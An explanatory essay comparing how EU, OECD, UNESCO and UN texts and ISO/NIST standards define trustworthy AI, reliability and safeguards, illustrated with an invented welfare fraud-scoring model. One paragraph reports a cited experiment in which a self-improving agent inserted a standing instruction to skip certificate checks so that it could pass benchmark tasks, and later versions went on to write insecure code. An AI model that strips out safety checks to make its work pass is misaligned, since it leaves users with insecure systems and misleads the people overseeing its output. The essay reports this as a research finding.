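# What "trustworthy" means in AI ethics frameworks: reliability and safeguards against societal harm

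## What does "trustworthy" mean when it is said of an AI system?

Trustworthy AI is a policy term for artificial intelligence that people would have good reason to depend on. In April 2019 an EU expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which also aims for trustworthy AI. Standards bodies have since given the term technical definitions, and the EU has written much of the concept into law. Published sets of principles or requirements like these are called AI ethics frameworks. Their lists differ, but nearly all require that the system work reliably and that safeguards keep it from harming people and society.

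The frameworks cover far more than chatbots. The OECD defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes software that analyzes X-rays and software that ranks tax returns for inspection.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something extra. A traveller who plans an early flight around an alarm clock relies on it and will be disappointed if it doesn't ring, but the clock has not betrayed them. If a friend had promised to call at five and then decided to sleep in, the traveller could fairly feel let down. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this distinction in 1986, and the entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a mark of the difference between trust and mere reliance. Philosophers disagree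 about the extra part, which might be an expectation of goodwill, of moral commitment, or of an interest in keeping the relationship going.

Trust is an attitude in which a person accepts being vulnerable to what another will do, which is why close monitoring, past a certain point, leaves less room for trust. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the other party that would justify the trust. People can trust swindlers and distrust honest strangers, so either can exist without the other. An advertising campaign for an AI product may raise trust in it without changing its trustworthiness.

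Researchers fairly often confuse trust with trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found measurements of trust being used as measurements of trustworthiness. A questionnaire about confidence, or a count of how often people follow a system's advice, records what users think of the system. Determining whether they are right requires evidence about the system itself.

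If trust requires goodwill, an AI system, like an alarm clock, can be reliable but not trustworthy, and some philosophers draw this conclusion about all machines. AI ethics frameworks use "trustworthy" more loosely, for properties that would justify people in depending on a system and on the organisations behind it.

### Five properties that come apart

An invented case helps keep the technical terms separate. A welfare agency receives 100,000 claims for housing benefit a year and cannot investigate them all. It trains a model on past claims and the results of fraud investigations. The model scores each new claim, and any claim above a threshold goes to an investigator, who may withhold payment during the check.

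**Reliability** has a standard definition, set out in a 2022 specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses that definition, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Somebody must therefore have written down the requirements, and an item that is reliable under the given conditions may fail under others. The welfare agency might require its model to catch 80 percent of fraudulent claims and to flag no more than 2 percent of honest ones, month after month, on the present claim form. A model that does so is reliable, even if it has other faults.

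**Robustness**, in the ISO sense, is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in varied circumstances. The agency's model would be reliable but not robust if it ran faultlessly for two years, then started making errors when the form got a new layout or a recession brought in applicants unlike any in the old records.

Sources define robustness differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research by independent experts, defines it as behaving *safely* in a wide range of circumstances. If the model passed every claim it could not match to its training data to a human clerk, it would leave half the claims unscored after the recession. That would be poor robustness by the ISO definition, because performance would have collapsed, but fairly good robustness by the report's definition. The European Commission's experts broaden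 the term further to include the system's social environment.

**Validity**, the property most easily overlooked, means that a system measures or decides what its intended use calls for, rather than a poor substitute. The agency wants to find fraud, but its records contain only the fraud that investigators found. Fraud that nobody looked into is labeled as honest. If investigators concentrated on one district, the model will learn, in part, to predict where they went, and it may do so very consistently for years. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem goal misspecification, meaning that the objective developers specify is an imperfect proxy for their intended goal.

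For this reason, engineers separate verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it does the job under real conditions of use. A model can pass verification and fail validation if the specification was wrong. The opposite can also happen. The agency could thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims and train the model on those, so that it learns to detect fraud itself, but the service might still crash at the end of every month when claims peak. In the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, 34 of the 43 papers on trustworthiness explicitly offered neither verification nor validation.

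**Safety** means, roughly, the absence of unacceptable harm. NIST adopts the ISO wording that a system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A reliable system can still be unsafe. In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a gun fired in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but much less safe in the mall. The same is true of whole installations. Leveson points out that a chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while polluting everything around it.

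As in the mall example, the benefit model can cause harm without malfunctioning. If an honest tenant's claim scores above the threshold, the rent can fall due while the investigator holds the payment. Conversely, a model that breaks down every second week may be quite safe if clerks take over the claims each time and pay them on schedule.

**Security** is the ability to resist attack by keeping unauthorised people from reading, altering or disabling the system. A fraud ring that learns the model's threshold can shape its claims to stay just below it, and a thief may want the claimants' files. A badly secured model can run for years without incident if nobody attacks it. Security also does not make a system fair, and NIST lists "highly secure but unfair" systems among the undesirable combinations.

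Some papers define reliability more broadly than ISO does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the term for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, and include consistency, robustness, predictability and safety under it. By safety they mean only limits on how bad a failure can get. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. The broad definition makes engineering sense because an average success rate leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. The narrower ISO definition has a different advantage. It leaves open whether a reliable system is safe, which the broad one settles by definition.

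### Two questions for the agency

The OECD's principle on robustness, security and safety covers the two concerns found across the frameworks, which are whether a system works as intended and what protects people when things go wrong. AI systems should function appropriately throughout their life cycle, from design to retirement, under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely retire it.

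Harm or undesired behaviour is enough to trigger that last clause, even if the system has not broken down. This matters for the welfare agency. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent. A model that exactly meets its requirements catches 800 of them, but it also flags 2 percent of the 99,000 honest claims, which is 1,980. Investigators receive 2,780 files, about 71 percent of which concern people who have done nothing wrong. The model works as intended, in that it does what the agency specified, but nearly two thousand honest households still face a fraud check and perhaps a missed payment.

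Safeguards protect claimants through technical or organisational measures that prevent, limit or repair harm. The agency could keep paying until an investigator has looked at the file, or let investigators overrule the score. It could have outsiders audit the flags each quarter. It could also tell claimants that a model picked them out and give them a way to contest it. Under its transparency principle, the OECD wants people whom an AI system adversely affects to have the information to challenge its output. The glossary definition by Bengio and colleagues covers only measures to prevent harm, so it leaves out repair, which matters most to a tenant whose payment has already stopped.

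Some of the damage may be societal, meaning that it harms a shared interest such as equality, democracy or the rule of law, and not only individual tenants. If the system mainly flags people from one ethnic group, and members of that group stop claiming money the law entitles them to, the state is treating people less equally, in addition to the losses each person suffers. The ISO definition of safety lists life, health, property and the environment, and does not obviously cover this kind of harm.

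### Who writes the documents, and which of them bind

*Ethics guidelines* usually come from expert panels, companies or professional bodies. The EU guidelines were written by 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, who revised them after a public consultation drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines are not meant to be legally binding, according to the legal news site LexBlog.

States adopt *intergovernmental recommendations*. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society helped to prepare the OECD Recommendation, but ministers adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in 2024. It is not legally binding, unlike OECD Decisions, which bind all members except those that abstain. It is a political commitment, and the governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to carry it out.

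*Technical standards* supply the definitions and test procedures that principles leave out. Committees of specialists write them, in bodies such as ISO and IEC, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The NIST definitions come from a risk management framework that is similar, though a government agency wrote it. That framework is being revised.

*Laws* impose binding duties. The main example, the EU's AI Act of 2024, imposes them on "high-risk" systems, those whose purpose makes them sensitive for safety or people's rights. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, trace the Act's requirements to the 2019 guidelines and read the Act as translating those guidelines into obligations. So a voluntary text can matter a good deal if legislators use it as a draft. But an ethics guideline by itself gives no one, including the tenant with the unpaid rent, anything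 to enforce in court.

### The whole of the meaning, or a part

The structure of the OECD, NIST and EU texts suggests that trustworthiness involves more than reliability and safeguards. Robustness, security and safety together make up one of the OECD's five principles. NIST calls being "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and lists six other characteristics, including fairness, privacy and accountability. Under the EU guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust.

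Academic usage leans the same way. Of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 21 mentioned transparency as a dimension of trustworthiness, while only three mentioned reliability and three mentioned safety. These counts are weak evidence of what the word means, because the papers come from ethics conferences and many of them link trustworthiness to accuracy or reliability without using the standard terms. Still, they suggest that a definition based on reliability alone would surprise many researchers in the field.

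There is also a case for the simpler view. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the AI Act in effect uses "correct functioning" as a proxy for trustworthiness, so a system counts as trustworthy in its context if it keeps meeting a set of explicit requirements. This resembles reliability, but it covers the whole of trustworthiness only because the legislator has included requirements such as transparency, human oversight and sound data governance. Much of the disagreement may be about how much to include in what a system is required to do.

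Suppose the welfare agency's model meets its specification, investigators catch the wrong flags within days, and every household gets its money. A claimant might still ask why the model picked them, whether the agency had any right to use their data, or who decided that the state should score tenants for fraud. Are those questions about whether the system is trustworthy, or about something else?

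## How do the EU, OECD and UN texts define trustworthy AI?

Under the main international texts, the claimant's questions are about trustworthiness. The right to use the data, the reason the model picked one household over another, and the decision to score tenants in the first place all fall under the texts' principles for trustworthy AI. The texts link these principles to the word in quite different ways. The EU's expert group wrote an explicit three-part definition. The OECD uses "trustworthy" throughout its Recommendation without defining it. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, first described trustworthiness as a value that AI should live up to, and eighteen months later as the result of putting the text's principles into practice.

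### Lawful, ethical and robust

The European Commission set up its expert group in June 2018 and asked it for two documents, one of ethics guidelines and one of policy and investment recommendations. Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the group's work, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the guidelines came first, about nine months later.

The summary on the European Commission's website defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. In the full text, the experts add that each component is necessary but not sufficient on its own, and that all three must hold throughout the system's life cycle. The welfare agency could fail on just one of them. A statute might authorise the fraud model while the agency hides from claimants how it works, which would be lawful but hard to reconcile with the ethical component. The agency might obey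 the law and explain itself fully, but use a model that fails when the claim form changes. Or the model might work reliably but use data that the agency had no right to use.

The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI assume compliance with existing law and focus on the other two components of trustworthy AI, ethics and robustness. The ethical component rests on four principles derived from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions.

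Reliability and safeguards belong to the robust component. The experts reason that even when a system's purpose is ethical, people must be confident that it will do no unintentional harm. It should therefore perform safely, securely and reliably, and its makers and users should plan safeguards against unintended adverse impacts. This is close to the two-part definition found across AI ethics frameworks, but here it explains only one of three components.

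The word "unintended" limits the safeguards in that sentence to accidents. If the agency's managers, short of money, deliberately set the threshold low in poor districts because people there rarely appeal, the model would be doing what they wanted. Those safeguards would not apply, and a critic would have to rely on the ethical component or the law.

Robustness in this sense has a technical and a social side. On the technical side, the system must be sound enough for its field of use and its stage in the life cycle. The social side concerns the setting in which it operates. Two cities could run identical copies of the benefit model. One might have caseworkers who know the families and an advice office nearby, while the other has an online form and a six-month queue for appeals. The software would be equally sound in both, but a wrong flag would do far more damage in the second. The experts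 develop the technical side at length but say little about the social side beyond an instruction to consider context, so it is hard to say what would count as failing the social requirement.

The glossary of the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI acknowledges that trust is not usually ascribed to machines, and extends it to the people and processes involved in a system's life cycle. A well-built model could therefore be untrustworthy if the agency using it never answers letters.

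### What changed after the December draft

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had published an earlier version for comment, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which gave trustworthy AI only two components. AI should have an "ethical purpose", which included compliance with the law, and it should be "technically robust and reliable". The reason given for the second was that a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm even when intentions are good.

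The final version made lawfulness a separate component, dropped "reliable" from the headline definition, and added a social dimension to robustness. It also dropped the phrase about technological mastery and states only that AI systems can cause unintentional harm even with good intentions. The draft's wording suggested that a sufficiently skilled engineer could prevent every unintended harm, whereas the final wording allows that a system may cause harm even when its makers have fully mastered it.

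The requirements also changed, from ten in the draft to seven in the final guidelines. The draft listed its ten alphabetically to stress that all were equally important. Matching the two lists by content shows what happened to each of the draft's requirements.

| Requirement in April 2019 | What it covers | Counterpart in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Informed decisions by users; people who can supervise the system | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy |
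| Technical robustness and safety | Security, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, legitimate access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanations, notice that one is dealing with an AI system | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility; involvement of those affected | Non-discrimination; design for all |
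| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on society, other living beings and future generations | No separate requirement |
| Accountability | Responsibility for outcomes, audits, redress | Accountability |

Nine of the draft's ten requirements concern the system, its data, its users or the individuals it affects, and the tenth, accountability, concerns who answers for the system. None is devoted to society as a whole. The draft's principle of doing no harm covers threats to the democratic process and calls for protecting societies from ideological polarization, but no separate requirement would have made developers work through these concerns.

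The experts could not agree about scoring citizens, an issue close to the benefit model. The draft's chapter on fundamental rights says that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring. A few pages later, the chapter on "critical concerns" allows scoring in a limited social domain as long as citizens can see how the procedure works and, ideally, opt out. A note at the start of that chapter says that members disagreed about how much concern the uses discussed there raise, and invites public comment. A fraud score for housing benefit would probably count as scoring in a limited domain, but an opt-out would defeat its purpose because people committing fraud would be the first to use it.

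### Inside "technical robustness and safety"

The merged requirement has four parts, all of which have forerunners in the draft. Here the guidelines come nearest to engineering.

*Resilience to attack and security* means protecting the system against people who would exploit its weaknesses. Attackers may target the training data, the model, or the underlying hardware and software. The experts also want developers to consider unintended uses and abuse by malicious actors.

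*Fallback plan and general safety* covers what happens when something goes wrong. The draft already gave the two standard examples, in which a system switches from a statistical procedure to fixed rules or asks a human operator before continuing. The agency could use either if its model received a claim unlike any in its training data. The draft made safety a separate requirement and defined it as the system doing what it is supposed to do without harming users' physical integrity, resources or the environment. The final version refers instead to harm to living beings and the environment. Neither wording fits well the serious harm suffered by a family that loses its flat because of a wrong flag.

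*Accuracy* is the ability to make correct judgements, such as sorting a claim into the right category. Where a system cannot avoid occasional errors, the experts want it to indicate how likely they are. If each file noted that roughly seven flags in ten concern honest claimants, the agency's investigators might well open the interview differently.

Under *Reliability and reproducibility*, the guidelines define a reliable AI system as one that works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. Reproducibility means that an experiment with the system shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had linked the two in its draft, warning that a lack of reproducibility can lead to unintended discrimination.

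The EU experts define reliability differently from ISO, which can cause confusion. Under the ISO definition, an item is reliable if it performs as required under set conditions for a set period. The EU experts' definition concerns how a system copes when inputs and situations vary, which ISO would call robustness. They use "robust" more broadly, to cover safety, security, safeguards and the social setting. An engineer who certifies the benefit model as reliable on the present claim form has met the ISO definition but has shown little about whether the model meets the European one.

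"Works properly" also has no numerical threshold, and no indication of who decides what is proper. This was probably unavoidable in a document meant to cover everything from song recommendations to medical treatment, the draft's own two examples. In July 2020, after a trial with volunteers, the group published a self-assessment checklist for developers, but the definition stayed as open as before.

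### Society as a separate requirement

Under the new requirement on societal and environmental well-being, developers and deployers should assess a system's effects on institutions, democracy and society at large, as well as on individuals. They should take particular care where the system affects political decisions or elections. This requirement is the guidelines' clearest recognition of societal harm, and it is separate from technical robustness, the requirement that includes reliability. An assessor could therefore find that a system meets every criterion for technical robustness without learning whether an ethnic group has stopped claiming benefits it is entitled to.

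In a note to the principle of preventing harm, the guidelines state that harms may be collective as well as individual, and may include damage to the social, cultural and political environment. If the robust component is meant to prevent unintentional harm, it should in principle cover unintentional harm of this kind too. But none of the four parts of technical robustness provides a way to find it. The guidelines require an assessment of societal effects but are less firm about what to do with the results, and they don't state how much damage to an institution would be too much.

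### The OECD: five principles and no definition

Article I of the OECD Recommendation defines AI systems, their life cycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders, but not "trustworthy". The word appears in the heading of the five principles, "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", and readers have to infer its meaning from the principles themselves. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation must treat the principles as complementary and consider them as a whole, so a country cannot adopt the one on safety and leave out the one on human rights.

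Robustness, security and safety is principle 1.4 of the OECD's five AI principles, and has had three clauses since the 2024 revision. The other four principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; and accountability.

Clause (a) requires systems to function appropriately, even under foreseeable misuse, and to pose no unreasonable safety or security risks. The 2019 version mentioned only safety risk. What the clause requires depends mostly on "appropriately" and "unreasonable", which the text doesn't define. But "unreasonable" makes clear that some risk is acceptable, so a country that took the clause literally would not have to ban a system because it sometimes fails.

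Clause (b), on overriding, repairing or retiring a system that risks undue harm, is new and applies only "as appropriate". In its list of changes, the OECD describes this as done "by human interaction", but the clause does not include those words, so an automatic cut-off would seem to satisfy it.

Clause (c), also new, calls for mechanisms to strengthen the integrity of information, where technically feasible and with respect for freedom of expression. The OECD explains that misinformation and disinformation have grown in importance since the arrival of generative AI. The clause fits oddly with the other two, because a text generator that produces thousands of plausible false news stories may be working perfectly, and the damage falls on public debate more than on any one reader. The OECD has therefore included a societal harm in its principle on robustness, which the EU experts did not do.

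The revision also moved two requirements from this principle to principle 1.5, on accountability, which the OECD considered the most appropriate place for them. Under the 2019 version, which UNESCO reproduced the following year in a collection of AI principles, AI actors (the people and organisations that play an active part in the life cycle) were to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and to manage risk systematically at every phase. The 2019 text introduced traceability with the words "to this end", as a means of making systems robust, secure and safe.

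The move widened the scope of records and risk management. Under accountability, AI actors answer for respecting all the other principles as well as for a system's proper functioning, so records and risk management now serve human rights and transparency as much as safety. The 2019 list of risks included privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The revised list covers harmful bias, human rights (including safety, security and privacy), labour rights and intellectual property. The agency's risk register, which would previously have been about the model, should now also record, for instance, the model's effects on investigators' working conditions.

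Readers can easily miss the change because the OECD's explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, still reflects the 2019 text. It presents traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep systems robust, safe and secure.

Among the OECD's five principles, the word "safeguards" appears only in 1.2, on the rule of law and human rights, and not in 1.4. Under 1.2, AI actors are to put in place "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight". Since 2024 these must also address misuse, intentional or not, and uses outside the intended purpose. The OECD's safeguards therefore protect rights and democratic values at least as much as they protect against system failures. Most of the protection against societal harm is also in 1.2, or in 1.1, which includes reducing economic, social and gender inequalities.

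### Why governments want AI to be trustworthy

The European and OECD texts both promote trustworthy AI partly for economic reasons. In its preamble, the OECD calls trustworthiness a key factor in the spread and adoption of AI, and hopes to make it a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The European draft described trustworthy AI as a way to gain users' trust, speed up adoption and build a distinctive European brand.

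There is nothing wrong with this, since people may well buy more of a product if they have good reason to depend on it. But a government that mainly wants people to adopt AI needs them to trust it, and might try to raise that trust without improving the systems. The definitions guard against this as long as they describe properties of systems and organisations. UNESCO's first attempt at a definition came close to describing the public's state of mind instead.

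### UNESCO: from a value to an outcome

UNESCO's General Conference decided in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Like the OECD's recommendation, it would not be binding, but member states would report periodically on how they had implemented it. A group of experts had until the end of April 2020 to write a first draft.

UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working document of 10 April, reports that a UN round table had found preliminary consensus on fifteen principles, including reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness and reliability are therefore separate principles of the same rank. The paragraph on trustworthiness explains only that societies will not accept new technologies without it, then discusses the social, economic, political and cultural conditions under which people would accept a computer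 as doing a given task.

Annex 3, the document's long table of possible principles, has an entry for "Trust" (number 20) but does not define trustworthy AI. The entry summarises what Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found in a 2019 survey of 84 AI ethics guidelines. Some of those guidelines called for trustworthy technology, others for trustworthy developers and organisations or trustworthy "design principles", and others stressed the importance of customers' trust. One warned against trusting AI too much. The entry shows how loosely people were using the word, which may be why the experts could not adopt it as it was.

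The same annex quotes a 2020 survey by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, which found principles on safety and security in 81 percent of the documents it examined. The survey's description of safety includes performing as intended. Several other principles were more common. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all of the documents, privacy and accountability in 97 percent each, and transparency and explainability in 94 percent.

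In its working document, UNESCO also warned the experts that an AI technology can be safe, secure, legally compliant and economically beneficial and still harm human rights, autonomy, dignity or mental health. It suggested that anyone assessing AI in the public sector should first ask whether it is appropriate in that area at all, and only then which method to use.

The experts' first text, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (15 May 2020), lists trustworthiness fifth of six values. The others are human dignity, human rights, leaving no one behind, living in harmony and protection of the environment. The first of two short paragraphs on trustworthiness describes it as a socio-technical concept, implying that the way people develop and use AI should "inspire, instead of infringing on, trust among people and in AI systems".

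On its own, that would confuse trustworthiness with trust, but the second paragraph largely corrects this. It says that developers and users must earn trust in each context of use, and that people should have good reason to trust that the technology brings benefits while adequate measures mitigate its risks. The phrase about mitigating risks is the closest the passage comes to mentioning safeguards, and it doesn't mention reliability.

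UNESCO put the May draft out for comment over the summer. The public consultation drew more than 800 responses, about a thousand people took part in regional meetings and workshops, and together they produced more than 50,000 comments. The revised text, dated 7 September, is UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Its opening parts place noticeably more emphasis on harm and control. In May the stated aim was that AI should benefit people, societies and the environment; in September the experts added "and to prevent harm". The revised text offers societies a basis to accept or reject AI technologies, while the May draft offered only guidance. The definition of the life cycle, which already ran from research to disassembly and included maintenance and operation, now also covers financing, validation, and monitoring and evaluation.

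The Recommendation that the General Conference adopted in November 2021 has four values, and trustworthiness is not among them. Paragraph 12, which comes before the values and principles, describes trustworthiness as an outcome of putting the principles into practice. The paragraph keeps the May draft's idea that people should have good reason to trust that AI brings benefits while adequate measures mitigate risks. It adds that an essential requirement for trustworthiness is thorough monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle by the relevant stakeholders, "as appropriate".

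Treating trustworthiness as an outcome of all the principles solves a logical problem in the May draft. If trustworthiness were a value like dignity or a healthy environment, someone could weigh it against them, and might conclude that a system was highly trustworthy even though it damaged people's dignity. That conclusion no longer makes sense when trustworthiness depends on every principle, and a ministry cannot earn the label by doing well on security but badly on fairness.

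The drawback is that "trustworthy" now means little on its own. To learn whether the agency's benefit model qualifies, an assessor would have to check it against all ten principles of the adopted text. The word adds only a duty to keep monitoring the model. That duty is useful because the model could satisfy every principle at launch and violate some of them a year later, and only monitoring would show it.

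None of the ten principles is called reliability, although the word had been on the UN round table's list. The closest is "safety and security", under which AI actors should avoid and address unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack. "Proportionality and do no harm" is broader. Under this principle, those who want to use AI must justify the choice by showing that the method is appropriate to a legitimate aim and does not go beyond what is necessary. The principle also rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The text does not define social scoring, so it is debatable whether the term covers a fraud score for benefit claims, but the agency would at least have to give its reasons for scoring anyone.

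### Is "safe" replacing "trustworthy"?

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It applies only to non-military AI. The resolution describes safe, secure and trustworthy systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible.

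The UN resolution is the broadest agreement on trustworthy AI so far, and has the loosest definition. It gives a single list of qualities for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so readers can't tell which qualities make a system safe and which make it trustworthy. Reliability is one of about nine on the list. Safeguards come later, among the steps the resolution encourages governments to take, along with risk management and testing before deployment.

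More recent international documents often have "safety" rather than "trustworthiness" in the title. One is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews evidence and is not an ethics framework. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include reliability problems, such as invented facts and faulty code, while systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The report therefore distinguishes systems that work badly from systems that damage society, much as the EU guidelines do, but it does not group the two under the word "trustworthy".

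The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, with thresholds above which it would consider those risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments are narrower than the OECD and UNESCO texts, and the central one is easier to check because it is clear whether a company has published a framework.

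"Trustworthy" is still in use alongside "safe". The OECD kept the word when it revised its Recommendation in 2024, though it strengthened the safety clause, and the General Assembly used both terms. The two now seem to serve different purposes. Governments and companies speak of safety and security when they are worried about the most capable general-purpose models and about severe harm. "Trustworthy" remains the usual word in texts that cover AI of every kind, including modest systems like the benefit model, whose dangers have more to do with fairness and redress than with catastrophe. The newer safety documents would therefore offer little help to the housing claimant.

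The table sets the four intergovernmental and expert texts side by side.

| Text | What must be trustworthy | Place of reliability | Place of societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | The system, and the people and processes around it | Part of "technical robustness and safety", one of seven requirements | A separate requirement, to assess effects on institutions, democracy and society |
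| OECD Recommendation, as revised in 2024 | AI systems; AI actors answer for them | "Function appropriately", in principle 1.4 | Mainly principles 1.1 and 1.2; information integrity in 1.4 |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | The whole life cycle of AI systems | No principle of that name; closest to "safety and security" | Throughout the values and principles, including a ban on social scoring |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2024 | Non-military AI systems | One quality in a list | Implied by human rights, inclusion and sustainable development |

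## How do engineering standards define trustworthiness?

The OECD wants AI systems to "function appropriately", and the EU experts want them to work properly. An inspector at the welfare agency could not measure either. Engineers began trying to define trustworthiness more exactly long before anyone wrote ethics guidelines for AI, because aircraft and telephone exchanges already depended on computers.

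### Faults, errors and failures

Fifteen years before the EU guidelines, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, set out the main vocabulary of dependability engineering, the study of how to build computer systems that people can count on. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. A second, more practical definition requires a system to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable, which means someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

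Dependability in this sense includes reliability, availability (being ready when needed), safety, integrity (freedom from improper alteration) and maintainability, but not fairness or transparency. Security also includes availability and integrity, and adds confidentiality.

In the taxonomy, a *fault* causes an *error*, which is a wrong state inside the system, and an error may lead to a *failure*, in which users no longer receive correct service. Suppose the agency's new form lets self-employed people enter a weekly income, and a programmer forgets to convert it to a monthly one. The missing conversion is a fault, which lies dormant until someone enters a weekly figure. The database then shows 400 a month for a person who earns about 1,700. This is an error, but it has not hurt anyone yet. If the low figure pushes the fraud score above the threshold and the claim goes to an investigator,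 the service has failed. That failure can act as a fault in the next system, such as a payment program that correctly carries out a mistaken order to stop the rent.

Avižienis and colleagues sort the remedies into fault prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting. The agency could prevent this fault with a form that accepts only monthly figures. It could tolerate it by sending implausible incomes to a clerk, so that the error never becomes a failure. Programmers could find and remove the fault by testing the form with weekly incomes before launch. Forecasting means estimating how many faults remain and how much damage they are likely to do.

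Machine learning creates new ways for faults to enter a system, including through test data. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one AI agent rewrites both another agent's instructions and its own method of improvement. Some of the benchmark tasks used website certificates that a careful program would reject. In response, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

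Whether a system has failed depends on its intended function. In the taxonomy, a service can fail because it departs from the specification or because the specification misdescribed that function. A wrong flag caused by the agency's skewed fraud records is therefore a service failure, even if the model passed every test. The taxonomy is less useful to a claimant who thinks the state should not score tenants at all, because that claimant objects to the function itself.

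*Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 US National Research Council report on networked systems such as the internet and the telephone network, defines a trustworthy system as one that does what is required despite environmental disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks, and does nothing else. A benefit system that got every fraud score right but leaked claimants' addresses to a marketing firm would violate the last condition. Avižienis and colleagues considered trustworthiness in this sense and dependability to have essentially the same goals.

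### From correct service to expectations

The current international definition is wider. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the specification from which NIST took its wording on reliability and safety, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition applies to products, services, data and organisations across all information technology, not only AI.

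An advisory group proposed the definition in 2019. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, the group collected contributions on existing standards and identified their common elements. It met seven times online, with an average of more than 20 people, and once in person. Because the definition had to suit so many fields, it was likely to be general.

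Expectations can cover much more than correct service. ISO/IEC give fifteen examples of characteristics that may matter, depending on the context. These include reliability, robustness, safety and security, but also privacy, accountability, transparency and usability. Fairness is not among them, and although a buyer may add it because the list is open-ended, one who checks only the fifteen examples could overlook it.

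The documents written for AI partly fill this gap. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) is a technical report that surveys the field and sets no levels of trustworthiness. It contains the same definition and adds that for machine-learning systems, trustworthiness also implies fairness, meaning the absence of inappropriate bias. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a general glossary for AI standards, treats bias and fairness under trustworthiness but gives societal impact a separate heading, much as the EU guidelines make it a separate requirement.

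### Whose expectations?

ISO/IEC (2020) defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, can be affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. Stakeholders in the benefit model include the agency, claimants, investigators, landlords and taxpayers. ISO/IEC chose this broad definition partly because some stakeholders may not know that a system exists. It also counts the broader society as a stakeholder, and notes that even an accurate AI system can confirm existing inequalities.

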